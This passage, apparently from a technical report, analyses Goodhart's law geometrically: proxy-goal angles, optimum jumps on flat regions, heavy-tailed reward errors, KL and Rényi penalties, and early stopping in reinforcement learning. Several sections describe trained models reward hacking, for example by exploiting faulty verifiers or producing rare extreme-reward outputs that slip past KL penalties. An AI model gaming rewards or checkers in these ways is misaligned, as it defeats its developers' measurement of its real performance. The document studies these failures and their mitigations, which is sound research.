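W is the region's Gaussian width, which Biau (2026) uses in *The Random Analyst* to study researchers who try many analyses and report the one that looks best. Suppose they choose by a score that has correlation ρ with each estimate's sampling error. Biau proves that, when the candidates are independent, the expected bias in the reported estimate is ρ times what it would be if they chose the largest estimate. Here ρ corresponds to cos θ.

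The derivation does not involve the boundary, and the region need not be convex. The result depends on the goal being linear, on the leftover e averaging zero whatever the proxy is, and on the goal and proxy having the same distribution. Curvature affects how widely the individual losses scatter around the average, and how large the worst one is. For goals of length one, a 1° error on the disc always produces a loss of 0.00015. On the square the same error usually produces no loss, but in one case in 90 the optimum jumps to another corner, and the loss then averages 0.014.

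A designer with one particular goal cannot rely on the average. For goals of length one in the plane, the average attainable gain H is the region's perimeter divided by 2π, because the boundary's radius of curvature is r = H + H″ and H″ averages zero over a full turn. The rectangle with corners (±5, ±1) has a perimeter of 24, so the average loss from an error of 0.02 radians is 0.00076. For the goal (0.01, 1) and the proxy (−0.01, 1), the loss was 0.10, about 130 times as much.

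At 90° the share lost is 100%, so optimising an unrelated proxy is, on average, equivalent to picking an option at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a setting where it is much worse. A robot with random controls falls over and leaves the world as it is, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward rearranges the world, and most arrangements are far worse for people than the present one. The Gaussian model excludes this because it treats the starting point as an average option. If the starting point already achieves a share s of the attainable gain, optimising the proxy improves on it, on average, only when cos θ exceeds s. For s = 0.9, the angle must be below 26°.

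### A ball, a cube and a simplex

With more than two attributes, the average displacement depends on the region's shape. With 1,000 attributes and an error of θ = 1°, the displacement on a ball is sin(θ/2) times the diameter, or 0.9% of the diameter.

On a cube where every attribute runs from −1 to 1, the optimum depends only on the signs of the weights, as on the rectangle. An attribute flips when its weights in g and p have opposite signs. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) gives the probability of this as θ/π. The two weights can be written as the dot products of one random vector in the plane with two fixed vectors at an angle θ. Their signs differ when the line perpendicular to the random vector passes between the fixed vectors, which happens with probability θ/π.

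At 1°, about 5.6 of the 1,000 attributes flip. Each flip moves the optimum by 2 along its own axis, so the displacement is 2 times the square root of the number of flips, while the diameter is 2√1000. Hence

displacement / diameter ≈ √(θ/π),

which is 7.5% at 1°. The square root makes improvement slow. As long as the cube has enough attributes for several to flip, reducing the angle to a hundredth reduces the displacement only to a tenth. But the attributes that flip hardly matter to the goal. At 1° their weights average 0.011 in size, compared with 0.80 for all attributes.

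A simplex models the choice of one option from many. Each option has its own coordinate, and choosing it means setting that coordinate to 1 and the rest to 0. Mixtures of options fill the rest of the region. Any two corners are √2 apart, which is the largest distance between any two points of the simplex, so switching from one option to another crosses the full diameter.

With 1,000 options, the best one scores W = 3.24 on average. The choice switches when the error exceeds the gap between the two leading options. For a small angle θ, the probability of a switch is about Wθ/√π, or 3% at 1°. When a switch occurs, the new choice scores only 0.016 lower on average.

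| Region, 1,000 attributes, 1° error | Displacement as a share of the diameter | Average share of the gain lost | Standard deviation of the loss, divided by its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 0.9% | 0.015% | 0.05 |
| cube | about 7.5% | 0.015% | 0.55 |
| simplex | 100% in 3% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.015% | 7 |

The cube and the simplex both have flat faces. The loss on the simplex comes from a single jump, whereas the loss on the cube is the sum of several small independent jumps, which partly average out.

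The variance of the best attainable value, h(g), is related to how fast the optimum moves. If each region is scaled so that its optima lie at distance 1 from the origin, this variance equals the expected dot product z_g·z_p, averaged over all values of cos θ from 0 to 1. On the ball the dot product is cos θ, which gives a variance of 1/2. On the cube it is 1 − 2θ/π, which gives 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, a value Biau derives by another method. On the simplex it is the probability that goal and proxy pick the same option, which gives about 0.12. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) proves that in Gaussian problems an unusually small variance of the maximum always goes together with an optimum that moves far under a small perturbation.

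A stable best value is not evidence of a stable choice. In one of Biau's examples, researchers report the largest of 2,981 independent estimates. The reported estimate has a standard deviation of 0.033 across studies, a third of the standard deviation for an analysis fixed in advance. But the probability that two studies choose the same analysis is only 1 in 2,981.

### Heavy-tailed and dependent errors

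When one option is chosen from many, the Gaussian result agrees with a formula for regressional Goodhart failure in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their proxy score is the true score plus independent noise. For each extra unit of proxy score, the expected true score rises by the true score's variance divided by the sum of the true score's and the noise's variances, which equals cos²θ. One factor of cos θ is the share of the gain kept when the option is chosen by proxy score instead of true score, and the other adjusts for the wider spread of the proxy scores.

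The formula also describes how the average true score of a fixed top fraction of options falls as noise increases. A fixed pass mark is different because noise changes how many options pass. In a case from *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026), 85% of options would pass without noise. Adding noise at first raises the average quality of the options that pass, because more drop out than enter, although the overall loss grows.

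With such noise alone, the true score would keep rising as optimisation became stronger. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a "gold" reward model replaced human judgement, the gold reward first rose and then fell. They conclude that either the noise must violate the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart failure is involved.

One possible violation is a heavy tail, where the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a million options have standard normal goal scores and independent errors with the same standard deviation, so goal and proxy scores have a correlation of 0.71. If the errors are normal, the option with the highest proxy score has an average goal score of 3.4, which is 0.71 times the highest goal score available. If instead the probability of an error larger than t falls like e^(−√(ct)), with c chosen to keep the standard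 deviation the same, the largest error is around 40, far above any goal score. The option with that error then has the highest proxy score, and its goal score averages only about 0.2.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal score of these options returns to the average over all options as the threshold rises. It instead grows without limit if the error is independent and light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit.

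*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how much selection is safe when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. By its rule, the fraction of options selected should be at least about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between goal and proxy. This fraction is tan θ, where θ is the angle between them. With a correlation of 0.99, it is safe to select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If selection is stricter than the rule allows, goal and proxy can be negatively correlated among the selected options. This is because an option with a low goal score needs a large error to be selected, and under a power law, errors that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more.

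The harm from heavy-tailed errors also depends on the region. On the cube, a huge error in one weight can flip only one attribute. On the simplex, it determines the entire choice. On the ball, it pulls the optimum towards one attribute and away from all the others, so curvature does not protect against such errors.

Developers often try to limit such damage by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained model's outputs differ from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by producing extreme outputs very rarely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limits on Rényi divergence, which gives such rare outputs more weight, bound the reward. The chi-squared divergence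 in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is closely related, since the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence.

Errors that depend on the goal can cause failure even with light tails. If goal and error are jointly normal, dependence changes only the amount of true score gained per unit of proxy, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows. Other kinds of dependence are worse. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal score is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the goal score lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then correct on average at every goal score. But almost every option that passes a high threshold does so through a large error, and only options with middling goal scores have errors, so the average goal score cannot rise above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.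 It is actually 1, because options near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass, and at high thresholds this advantage becomes decisive.)

Strict selection favours options whose errors can be largest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has zero mean and the same variance at every goal score, but a heavier tail where the goal score is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal score of the selected options falls towards minus infinity. They also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the best test score scored 986 on the true goal, where the highest score was 56,539.

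The limited evidence on language models points more to dependence between error and goal than to heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models mostly looked light-tailed, so they suspect that this dependence explains the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the conditions for a good outcome are so narrow that harm from strong optimisation is the plausible default.

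The Gaussian model does, however, describe real reward optimisation well up to a point. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger gold model, then picked the response with the highest proxy score from up to 8,192 candidates. If this works like choosing among independent normal scores, the highest gold reward reached should grow like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. The fit used the number of candidates at which each proxy's gold reward peaked, so it does not test the Gaussian model under stronger optimisation, where dependent errors would do the most harm.

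## Preventing jumps by curving the region or the objective

An optimum can jump along a flat side because moving along that side changes the objective very little. A designer can curve the boundary or add a curved term to the objective, so that moving along the side worsens the objective more. For small errors, a single formula covers both remedies.

### The local formula

Suppose a smooth goal f has its optimum at a point on a smooth stretch of boundary, where its gradient ∇f points along the outward normal. The proxy's gradient differs slightly from ∇f. Let e be the part of that error along the boundary, since the part along the normal has no first-order effect on the choice.

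Take a step of length s along the boundary in the direction of e. The error adds es to the proxy's value. The boundary drops below its tangent plane by ½κs², where κ is its curvature, and this costs ½‖∇f‖κs². The goal itself may also bend. If its second derivative in this direction is H, it contributes ½Hs², which is negative for a concave goal. The total change is

es − ½(‖∇f‖κ − H)s²,

and it is largest at s = e/(‖∇f‖κ − H). With more attributes, the numbers become matrices:

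displacement ≈ (‖∇f‖ S − H)⁻¹ e.

S is the matrix of the boundary's curvatures, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. H is the matrix of the objective's second derivatives along the boundary's tangent plane. The gradient's length multiplies S because a steeper objective decreases more when the boundary curves away from its tangent plane.

On the disc of radius 5, the boundary curvature is 0.2. With a linear objective whose gradient has length one, H is zero, so an error of 0.02 moves the optimum by 0.02/0.2 = 0.10. On a flat side, S is zero, and if H is also zero, the formula divides by zero. A concave objective can make up for the missing boundary curvature because it makes −H positive.

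A goal that bends upwards has the opposite effect. The goal y + 0.05x² has its optimum on the disc at (0, 5), where H is 0.1. This cancels half the boundary's contribution, so the same error moves the optimum by about 0.20. If the coefficient of x² rises above 0.1, two optima replace (0, 5), one on each side of it.

Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The condition number of Riemannian approximation problems*, derive the formula for finding the point on a surface nearest to a given target. The goal is minus half the squared distance, so −H is 1 in every direction and the gradient's length is the distance to the target. If the surface is a circle of radius 5 and the target lies 5 units outside it, a sideways error of 0.02 in the target moves the nearest point by only 0.01. If the target lies inside, 0.1 from the centre, the same error moves the nearest point by about 1, and if the target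 is at the centre, every point on the circle is equally near. The movement is larger for a target inside the circle because the surface curves towards the target, so its curvature counts as negative.

The formula describes only the neighbourhood of one optimum, so it does not account for a distant option that is almost as good, such as the far edge of a dent.

Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2012), in *Tilt stability, uniform quadratic growth, and strong metric regularity of the subdifferential*, prove a bound that also covers corners. They build the constraints into the function being minimised by letting it be infinite outside the feasible region, then add a small linear term, called a tilt. Suppose that, for every small tilt, the tilted function rises from its minimum by at least c times the squared distance from the minimiser. Then changing the tilt by a vector v moves the minimiser by at most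 ‖v‖/(2c), whether the rise comes from the region or from the objective. Tilts are a useful test because, as *Characterizations of Tilt-Stable Local Minimizers of a Class of Matrix Optimization Problems* (2025) explains, they are first-order approximations of more general errors.

The rise must hold for every small tilt of the objective. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis give the example (|x| + |y|)², which rises at least as fast as the squared distance from its minimum at the origin. Its contours are squares standing on a corner. Subtracting t(x + y) for a small positive t makes all the points on one side of such a square tie for the minimum. An objective with flat contours can therefore cause the same kind of jump as a region with flat sides.

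### A quadratic penalty

On the rectangle with corners (±5, ±1), the goal (0.01, 1) and the proxy (−0.01, 1) have optima 10 apart. Now subtract (k/2)x² from both objectives. Along the top edge the goal becomes 1 + 0.01x − (k/2)x², which is largest at x = 0.01/k. The proxy's optimum is at x = −0.01/k, so

displacement = 0.02/k.

At k = 0.01 the displacement is 2, and at k = 0.1 it is 0.2. Below k = 0.002 the penalty is too weak to move either optimum from its corner, and the displacement remains 10.

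The penalty needs to act only in directions where the boundary is flat. On the cylinder from the earlier example, a term in z, the coordinate along its length, is enough because the boundary already curves in the other direction.

If the real goal is still the linear one, the penalty makes the result worse when the proxy is correct. With k = 0.01, a proxy with the correct weights selects x = 1 instead of x = 5 and loses 0.04. A proxy with the wrong sign on x selects x = −1, and the penalty reduces its loss from 0.10 to 0.06. The two changes are equal in size, so the penalty lowers the average loss only if the sign is wrong more than half the time.

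The trade-off changes when the goal is curved. Suppose the goal also loses 0.1x² for negative x, as in the earlier example of extremal failure. If the sign is wrong, the loss is then 2.6 without the penalty and 0.16 with it. If the sign is correct, the penalty still causes a loss of 0.04, so it reduces the expected loss if the sign is wrong more than about 1.6% of the time. The penalty is best understood as protection against possible losses at distant points.

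The designer can also choose the centre of the penalty. With (k/2)(x − 3)² and k = 0.01, the two optima are at x = 4 and x = 2. They are still 2 apart, but both lie where the bent goal is nearly linear, and the loss from the wrong sign is only 0.03. A sensible centre is therefore a point close to where the designer has tested the proxy.

### Blending the region with a ball

Molinaro curves the region instead, to let algorithms designed for strongly convex regions work on any convex region. The construction uses a region's gauge, the factor by which we must scale the region about the origin for its boundary to pass through a given point. For the rectangle, the gauge of (x, y) is the larger of |x|/5 and |y|. For a ball of radius r centred at the origin, it is the point's distance from the origin divided by r.

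Let K contain such a ball. For t between 0 and 1, the blended region consists of all points z with

(1 − t²) × (gauge of z in K)² + t² × ‖z‖²/r² ≤ 1.

The blended region is K at t = 0 and the ball at t = 1. It always lies inside K, so every option it contains is feasible.

The largest ball that fits in the rectangle has r = 1. With t = 0.1, the condition for points near the top edge simplifies to y² + 0.01x² ≤ 1, so the flat edge becomes part of the earlier ellipse that reaches 10 in x and 1 in y. The half-width shrinks from 5 to 4.5. The goal's optimum is now near (1, 1) and the proxy's is near (−1, 1), so the displacement falls from 10 to 2.0. The best available goal value drops from 1.05 to 1.005.

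The penalty with k = 0.01 also gave a displacement of 2. This is because the blended region's top edge has height 1 − t²x²/2 near its middle, so moving along the edge changes a linear goal in the same way as a penalty with k = t² would on the flat edge.

| t | Displacement from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) | Half-width | Best value of 0.01x + y | Best value of x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1.050 | 6.00 |
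| 0.05 | 7.8 | 4.86 | 1.020 | 5.82 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.49 | 1.005 | 5.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 3.57 | 1.001 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.41 |

The last column shows the loss for a goal that needed no protection, since its vertex margin on the rectangle was 45°. Blending with t = 0.1 still reduces the goal's value by over 10%.

Molinaro's Theorem 4 gives general guarantees. Suppose K also lies inside a ball of radius R with the same centre. Scaling the blended region up by a factor of

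√(1 + ((R/r)² − 1)t²)

is then enough to cover K, so the best value of a linear goal, measured from the centre, falls by at most this factor. For the rectangle with t = 0.1 the factor is 1.118, and the goal x + y loses exactly that much. Molinaro also proves that the blended region is strongly convex. The theorem measures this in the region's own gauge, but in ordinary distances the same proof gives μ = t²/r. The displacement is therefore at most θr/t², which is 2.0 in the example.

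The curvature comes from the squared distance in the definition. The squared distance from the centre to a midpoint is less than the average of the squared distances to the two endpoints, by a quarter of the squared distance between the endpoints. This leaves room for a ball around the midpoint.

The two guarantees conflict, especially on long regions. If the rectangle runs from −500 to 500 in x, blending with t = 0.1 again reduces the displacement to 2.0, but it also reduces the half-width from 500 to about 10 and the best value of 0.01x + y from 6 to 1.005.

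A more obvious construction, which shrinks K by a factor of 1 − t and places a ball of radius tr at each point of the shrunken set, does not prevent jumps. On the rectangle with t = 0.1, it rounds the corners but leaves a flat top edge 9 units long, and the optimum still jumps by 9.0. Molinaro explains the failure through the polar of K, the set of objectives whose best value on K is at most 1. The polar has a corner for each flat side of K and a flat side for each corner. The gauge formula in effect rounds the corners of the polar, which curves the flat sides of K.

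### Entropy regularisation

Learning systems often choose actions at random, with probabilities given by a policy. Each unit of probability on an action adds the same amount to the expected reward, so the best policy puts all the probability on the highest-valued action. If action A is worth 0.01 more than action B, A gets 100%, but an error that makes A worth 0.01 less than B cuts its probability to zero.

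Entropy regularisation rewards randomness by adding α times the policy's entropy to the objective, where α is called the temperature. The entropy is −Σ π ln π, summed over the action probabilities π. It is zero when one action is certain and ln n when n actions are equally likely. The best policy under this objective is the softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(value/α).

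At α = 0.1, an advantage of 0.01 gives action A a probability of 52.5% and a disadvantage of 0.01 gives it 47.5%, so the complete reversal becomes a shift of five percentage points. The local formula gives the same answer. At equal probabilities, the entropy's second derivative is −4, so −H = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and changing the slope by 0.02 moves the probability by 0.02/0.4 = 0.05.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version for language models trained on one or more reward functions. The model builds an answer step by step, and a reward k steps away counts γ^k as much as an immediate one, where γ is less than 1. Proposition 4.7 compares the softmax policies for two sets of rewards that never differ by more than ε. In every situation,

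total variation distance ≤ ε / (2α(1 − γ)).

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of actions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors in later rewards accumulate in the value of the current action. The factor 1/(2α) limits how fast softmax probabilities respond to a change in those values. Xu's result assumes that the weights for combining several rewards stay fixed when the rewards change.

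In the two-action example, suppose A's value falls by 0.01 and B's rises by 0.01. With only one step, γ is zero and the bound is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, almost exactly the actual shift. The bound is much weaker for long answers. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, it is informative (below 1) only when the reward errors are smaller than 0.002. It also covers only one step at a time, and small shifts at many steps can add up to a very different answer.

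Stability again lowers expected value. The softmax policy's expected value falls short of the best action's by at most α ln n, since otherwise choosing the best action with certainty would score higher even without the entropy bonus. With two actions the loss is small. But suppose one of 100,000 actions is clearly and correctly preferred, with a reward 0.5 higher than each of the others. At α = 0.1 its softmax probability is only 0.15%, because there are so many other actions. Xu calls the effect on behaviour blurring, and warns that a softmax policy may give noticeable probability to subtly flawed content whose reward is nearly the highest.

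Sometimes a designer wants a jump, but softmax dampens the effect of small corrections as much as that of small errors. Xu discusses small bonuses that break ties, such as one for the correct format when several answers are equally accurate. Without regularisation, even a bonus of 0.01 makes the model always choose the preferred format. With regularisation at α = 0.1, the same bonus raises the probability of that format only from 50% to 52.5%.

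### Penalties for leaving a reference distribution

Developers of language models more often penalise KL divergence from a reference model. The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference gives every option the same probability. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image-generating models, writes out the optimal policy for a penalty of weight β. For two outputs A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is

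(ratio under the reference) × e^((reward of A − reward of B)/β).

A good reference removes much of the blurring. If it already gives the best of the 100,000 options a probability of 50%, the advantage of 0.5 raises this to 99.3% at β = 0.1. The penalty also acts on every pair of outputs, but *GARDO* points out that the proxy misleads only for pairs that it ranks in the wrong order. For the other pairs, the penalty weakens a correct preference.

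*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies models trained with automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy but not in which direction, since it does not depend on which answers are correct. It keeps exploitation of the checker rare only if the reference policy rarely exploits it and the permitted divergence is small. For example, a KL limit of 0.1 allows an exploitation rate of 1% to rise to about 8%, and a rate of 10% to about 26%.

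*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that a KL penalty also limits how much the model can learn. It proposes penalising the squared length of the training gradient instead, to steer training towards flat optima, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly affect the reward and the proxy should be more accurate. Unlike adding curvature, this remedy does not try to hold the optimum in place. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the theory linking flat optima to accurate proxies assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually. Both assumptions may fail when a checker marks text as right or wrong.

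The KL penalty fails for a different reason when errors are heavy-tailed. Xu's bound depends on the largest error in any reward, and a heavy tail makes that error enormous. A policy can then produce the rare, extreme outputs that Kwa and colleagues describe with very little divergence. Suppose the reference produces a reward above T with probability 1/T³. If a policy raises that probability to 10/T and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of T unchanged, the average reward rises by about 15 for any large T. The KL divergence is 0.15 at T = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at T = 1,000,000. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112.

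In the same example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 at T = 1,000 and 18.4 at T = 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as outputs become more extreme. Zhang and colleagues compared the two penalties in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to attack the reward model. In both, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme rewards better than KL did, and the proxy more closely matched the reward model that stood in for the true goal.

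Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with extreme rewards under the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha. A policy that produced their highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so the KL penalty would easily prevent this shift. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and other reward models may have heavier tails.

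Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it may also remove distinctions the designer wants the agent to make. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

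## Reinforcement learning, where the feasible region is a polytope

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in each state it visits and collects rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The visit frequency of a state-action pair is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with a visit k steps ahead weighted by γ^k. The expected total reward, discounted in the same way, is the sum over all pairs of visit frequency times reward, so it is linear in the frequencies. A set of frequencies can come from a policy exactly when none is negative and the visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it. With finitely many states and actions, these are finitely many linear conditions, and the frequencies always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the possible sets of frequencies form a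 polytope. Its vertices come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out this standard result, which makes finding the best policy a linear problem over a polytope.

The rectangle with corners (±5, ±1) is the polytope of a simple problem. Suppose an agent is in state A five times out of six and in state B otherwise, whatever it does, and the discount factor γ is 5/6. The discounted visit frequencies then add up to 6, with 5 for A and 1 for B. The agent can go left or right in each state. Let x be its frequency of going right in A minus its frequency of going left there, and let y be the same difference in B. Then x ranges from −5 to 5 and y from −1 to 1. The goal (0.01, 1) gives a reward of 0.01 for going right in A and 1 for going right in B, and the negatives of those rewards for going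 left.

With n states and m actions, the polytope lies in a space of n(m − 1) dimensions because, as Jiang and colleagues prove, none of the n equations for the visits is redundant when γ is below 1. Here n(m − 1) is 2. Actions usually also affect which states come next, which makes the polytope less regular than a rectangle, but its faces are still flat.

### Steepest ascent

Karwowski and colleagues gave the first detailed geometric account of Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning. They follow an optimiser that starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, that direction is the proxy's gradient, so the goal also improves as long as the angle between the proxy's gradient and the goal's is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it, and from then on the goal may fall.

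In one example on the rectangle, the goal is (0.01, 1), the proxy is (−0.01, 1), and the agent starts at the centre, where it picks its actions at random. The path first climbs almost straight up to (−0.01, 1), and the goal's value rises from 0 to 0.9999. The path then turns left along the top edge to (−5, 1), and the goal's value falls to 0.95. The agent first learns the right action in B, where its choice has a large effect on the goal's value, and then learns the wrong action in A, where each visit has little effect.

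By the same reasoning as in the edge-slope test, the goal can fall along a face only if the angle θ between goal and proxy is larger than the angle φ between the proxy and the face's outward normal. In the example, θ is 1.15° and φ is 0.57°.

Longer optimisation makes a fall in true reward more likely, because no segment of the path is steeper than the one before it. If the second segment raised the proxy faster per unit of distance than the first, the straight line from the start of the first segment to the end of the second would also be steeper than the first. The polytope is convex, so it contains this line, and the optimiser would have taken it instead. As the slope of the path decreases, so does φ, and a smaller θ is enough to reduce the true reward.

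Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a two-state, two-action problem. They set γ to 0.9, drew one true reward function and two proxies at random, and trained policies on each at 30 levels of optimisation pressure, from almost random to almost fully optimised. With one of the proxies, the path turned when it met the boundary and the policy switched abruptly to a different vertex, so the true reward first rose and then fell. They attribute this to the angle passing a critical threshold, but they also state that this proxy was the closer of the two to the true reward. A threshold on the angle alone would not single out the closer proxy. Either the statement is a mistake or the two proxies' errors pointed in different directions, which can matter more than their size.

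### How often the true reward drops

To find out how common such reversals are, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in grid mazes, grids with a cliff edge, randomly generated environments and branching trees. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They controlled the optimisation pressure either by entropy regularisation or by a softmax over the actions' long-run values. They rescaled the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and measured the drop in true reward as its highest value at any level of pressure minus its value at full pressure.

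Of 30,400 results, 19.3% showed a drop of some size, and small drops were much more common than large ones. In a separate set of random environments, drops were larger at larger angles between goal and proxy, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8% of the variation. If the angles are in radians, the fitted line gives an average drop of 3% of the reward range at a right angle. The number of states made no measurable difference, and the number of actions made very little. One would expect a weak link with the angle on a polytope, where the result also depends on the direction of the error and on the vertex margin.

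A drop can be smaller than the loss. On the rectangle, the loss is 0.10 but the drop is only 0.05, because the path never passes through the goal's optimum at (5, 1). A proxy can lead to a distant wrong vertex without any drop if the goal rises all the way there. Curved boundaries can also cause drops. On the disc in the report's first example, a path that started at (0, 1) improved the goal until it met the edge, and then the goal fell as the path moved down the arc. The 19.3% figure therefore estimates how often further optimisation does harm in these environments, but not how often flat faces cause that harm.

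### Early stopping

A designer who knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the goal can stop the optimiser before the goal's value drops. Karwowski and colleagues apply the edge-slope test along the optimiser's path and stop as soon as the next segment's slope is less than sin θ, for a proxy of length one. On the rectangle with θ = 1.15°, the top edge fails the test, so the optimiser stops at (−0.01, 1). If the goal is (0.01, 1), stopping there gives it a value of 0.9999 instead of 0.95. But the goal could also be (−0.03, 1), which is within θ of the proxy too, and stopping early would then yield 1.0003 instead of 1.15.

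In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost a lot of true reward. The table shows these losses for training with entropy regularisation. The softmax method gave similar figures.

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| random environments | 10% | 0.1% |
| branching trees | 20% | 10% |
| grid mazes | 29% | 21% |
| grid mazes with a penalty for leaving a path | 41% | 36% |
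| grids with a cliff edge | 44% | 44% |

Even among the cases with a drop, stopping early did not always help. On the fitted line, the rule breaks even at a drop of about a fifth of the reward range. For smaller drops, it lost more than it saved on average.

The rule gives up a lot of reward because it stops when any goal within θ of the proxy would start to fall, even though most of those goals would still be rising. The policy may also still be very random at that point. At (−0.01, 1), the agent always goes right in B but goes right only 49.9% of the time in A, so it has learned almost nothing about A, the state it visits most.

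Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective that maximises the worst result over all goals within θ of the proxy. It subtracts a penalty that grows with a policy's distance from the line along the proxy's gradient. On the rectangle, this objective selects the same point as early stopping. Calculating the path exactly is impractical for large problems, since 100 states with five actions each allow about 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar worst-case approach without mapping the polytope. It trains a classifier to estimate how the policy's visit frequencies differ from those of a reference policy, computes the worst-case reward for those frequencies, and updates the policy against it.

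### Objections to the geometric account

In an online discussion of Karwowski and colleagues' work, one reader objected that training a language model is probably very unlike steepest ascent over visit frequencies, so the account may not explain failures there. Another participant, answering a different objection, acknowledged that practical methods adjust the policy and that moving directly through the frequencies assumes some foresight. The first objection concerns the optimiser's path more than its endpoint, because the proxy's best value occurs at a vertex whichever route the optimiser takes. But developers usually stop training a language model well before that point and penalise it for moving away from the reference model, so the path matters a great deal in practice.

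The first reader also pointed out that the diagrams make the angles look smaller than they are, because the arrows are not at right angles to the lines of equal reward. This drawing error does not affect the theorems, which use calculated angles. Before measuring an angle, Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of the reward that no policy can influence. On the rectangle, for example, adding a reward of 3 for every visit to state A would turn the raw reward vector through a large angle without changing the ranking of any two policies. The reader also noted that random reward functions with many entries are nearly at right angles to each other. This applies less to the survey, because mixing the two functions also produced smaller angles.

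A more basic objection was that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the goal everywhere, its optimum is at most 2ε worse than the best. In the well-known cases, the proxy is not even roughly right once behaviour changes, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of Karwowski's co-authors replied that the disagreement comes from how one measures closeness. The angle gives equal weight to every pair of state and action, while people judge a proxy by the situations that current behaviour produces. Suppose there are 100 pairs with rewards of similar size, and the goal and proxy agree on the ten that the agent usually visits but are unrelated on the other 90. The two look identical under current behaviour, but the angle between them is about 84°.

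On this reading, a small angle is a much stronger assumption than good performance in tests, and designers can seldom confirm it. Lukas, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises a 2025 analysis that supports this caution. It finds that many realistic training data sets do not guarantee that a policy optimised against the learned reward will do well on the true one in the worst case.

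Another reader expected early stopping to end training too soon to be useful. In a video game where an agent is rewarded for moving right, the agent at first becomes more likely to fall into a pit, and only later learns to jump over it. If the true goal rewarded falling into the pit, the agent's score on that goal would begin to drop once it learned to jump, so the rule would stop training there. The reply was that a limit on the angle rules out goals so opposed to the proxy. The experiments give some support to both sides, since the median reward lost by stopping early was negligible in random environments and 44% on the grids with a cliff.

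### Tied actions

Xu reaches the jump without using the polytope, by studying how the optimal policy changes with the reward. If every state has a single best action, and this remains true for all nearby rewards, the optimal policy changes continuously. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so in this case small enough changes in the reward leave the policy unchanged. If several actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy from one of these actions to another.

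To prove this, Xu adds a small amount ε to the long-run value of one tied action, leaves the values of the others unchanged, and works backwards to the reward function that would produce these values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet the favoured action is now the only best one. If the original policy divided its probability equally among m tied actions, (m − 1)/m of the probability shifts to the favoured action however small ε is, which is 90% when ten actions are tied.

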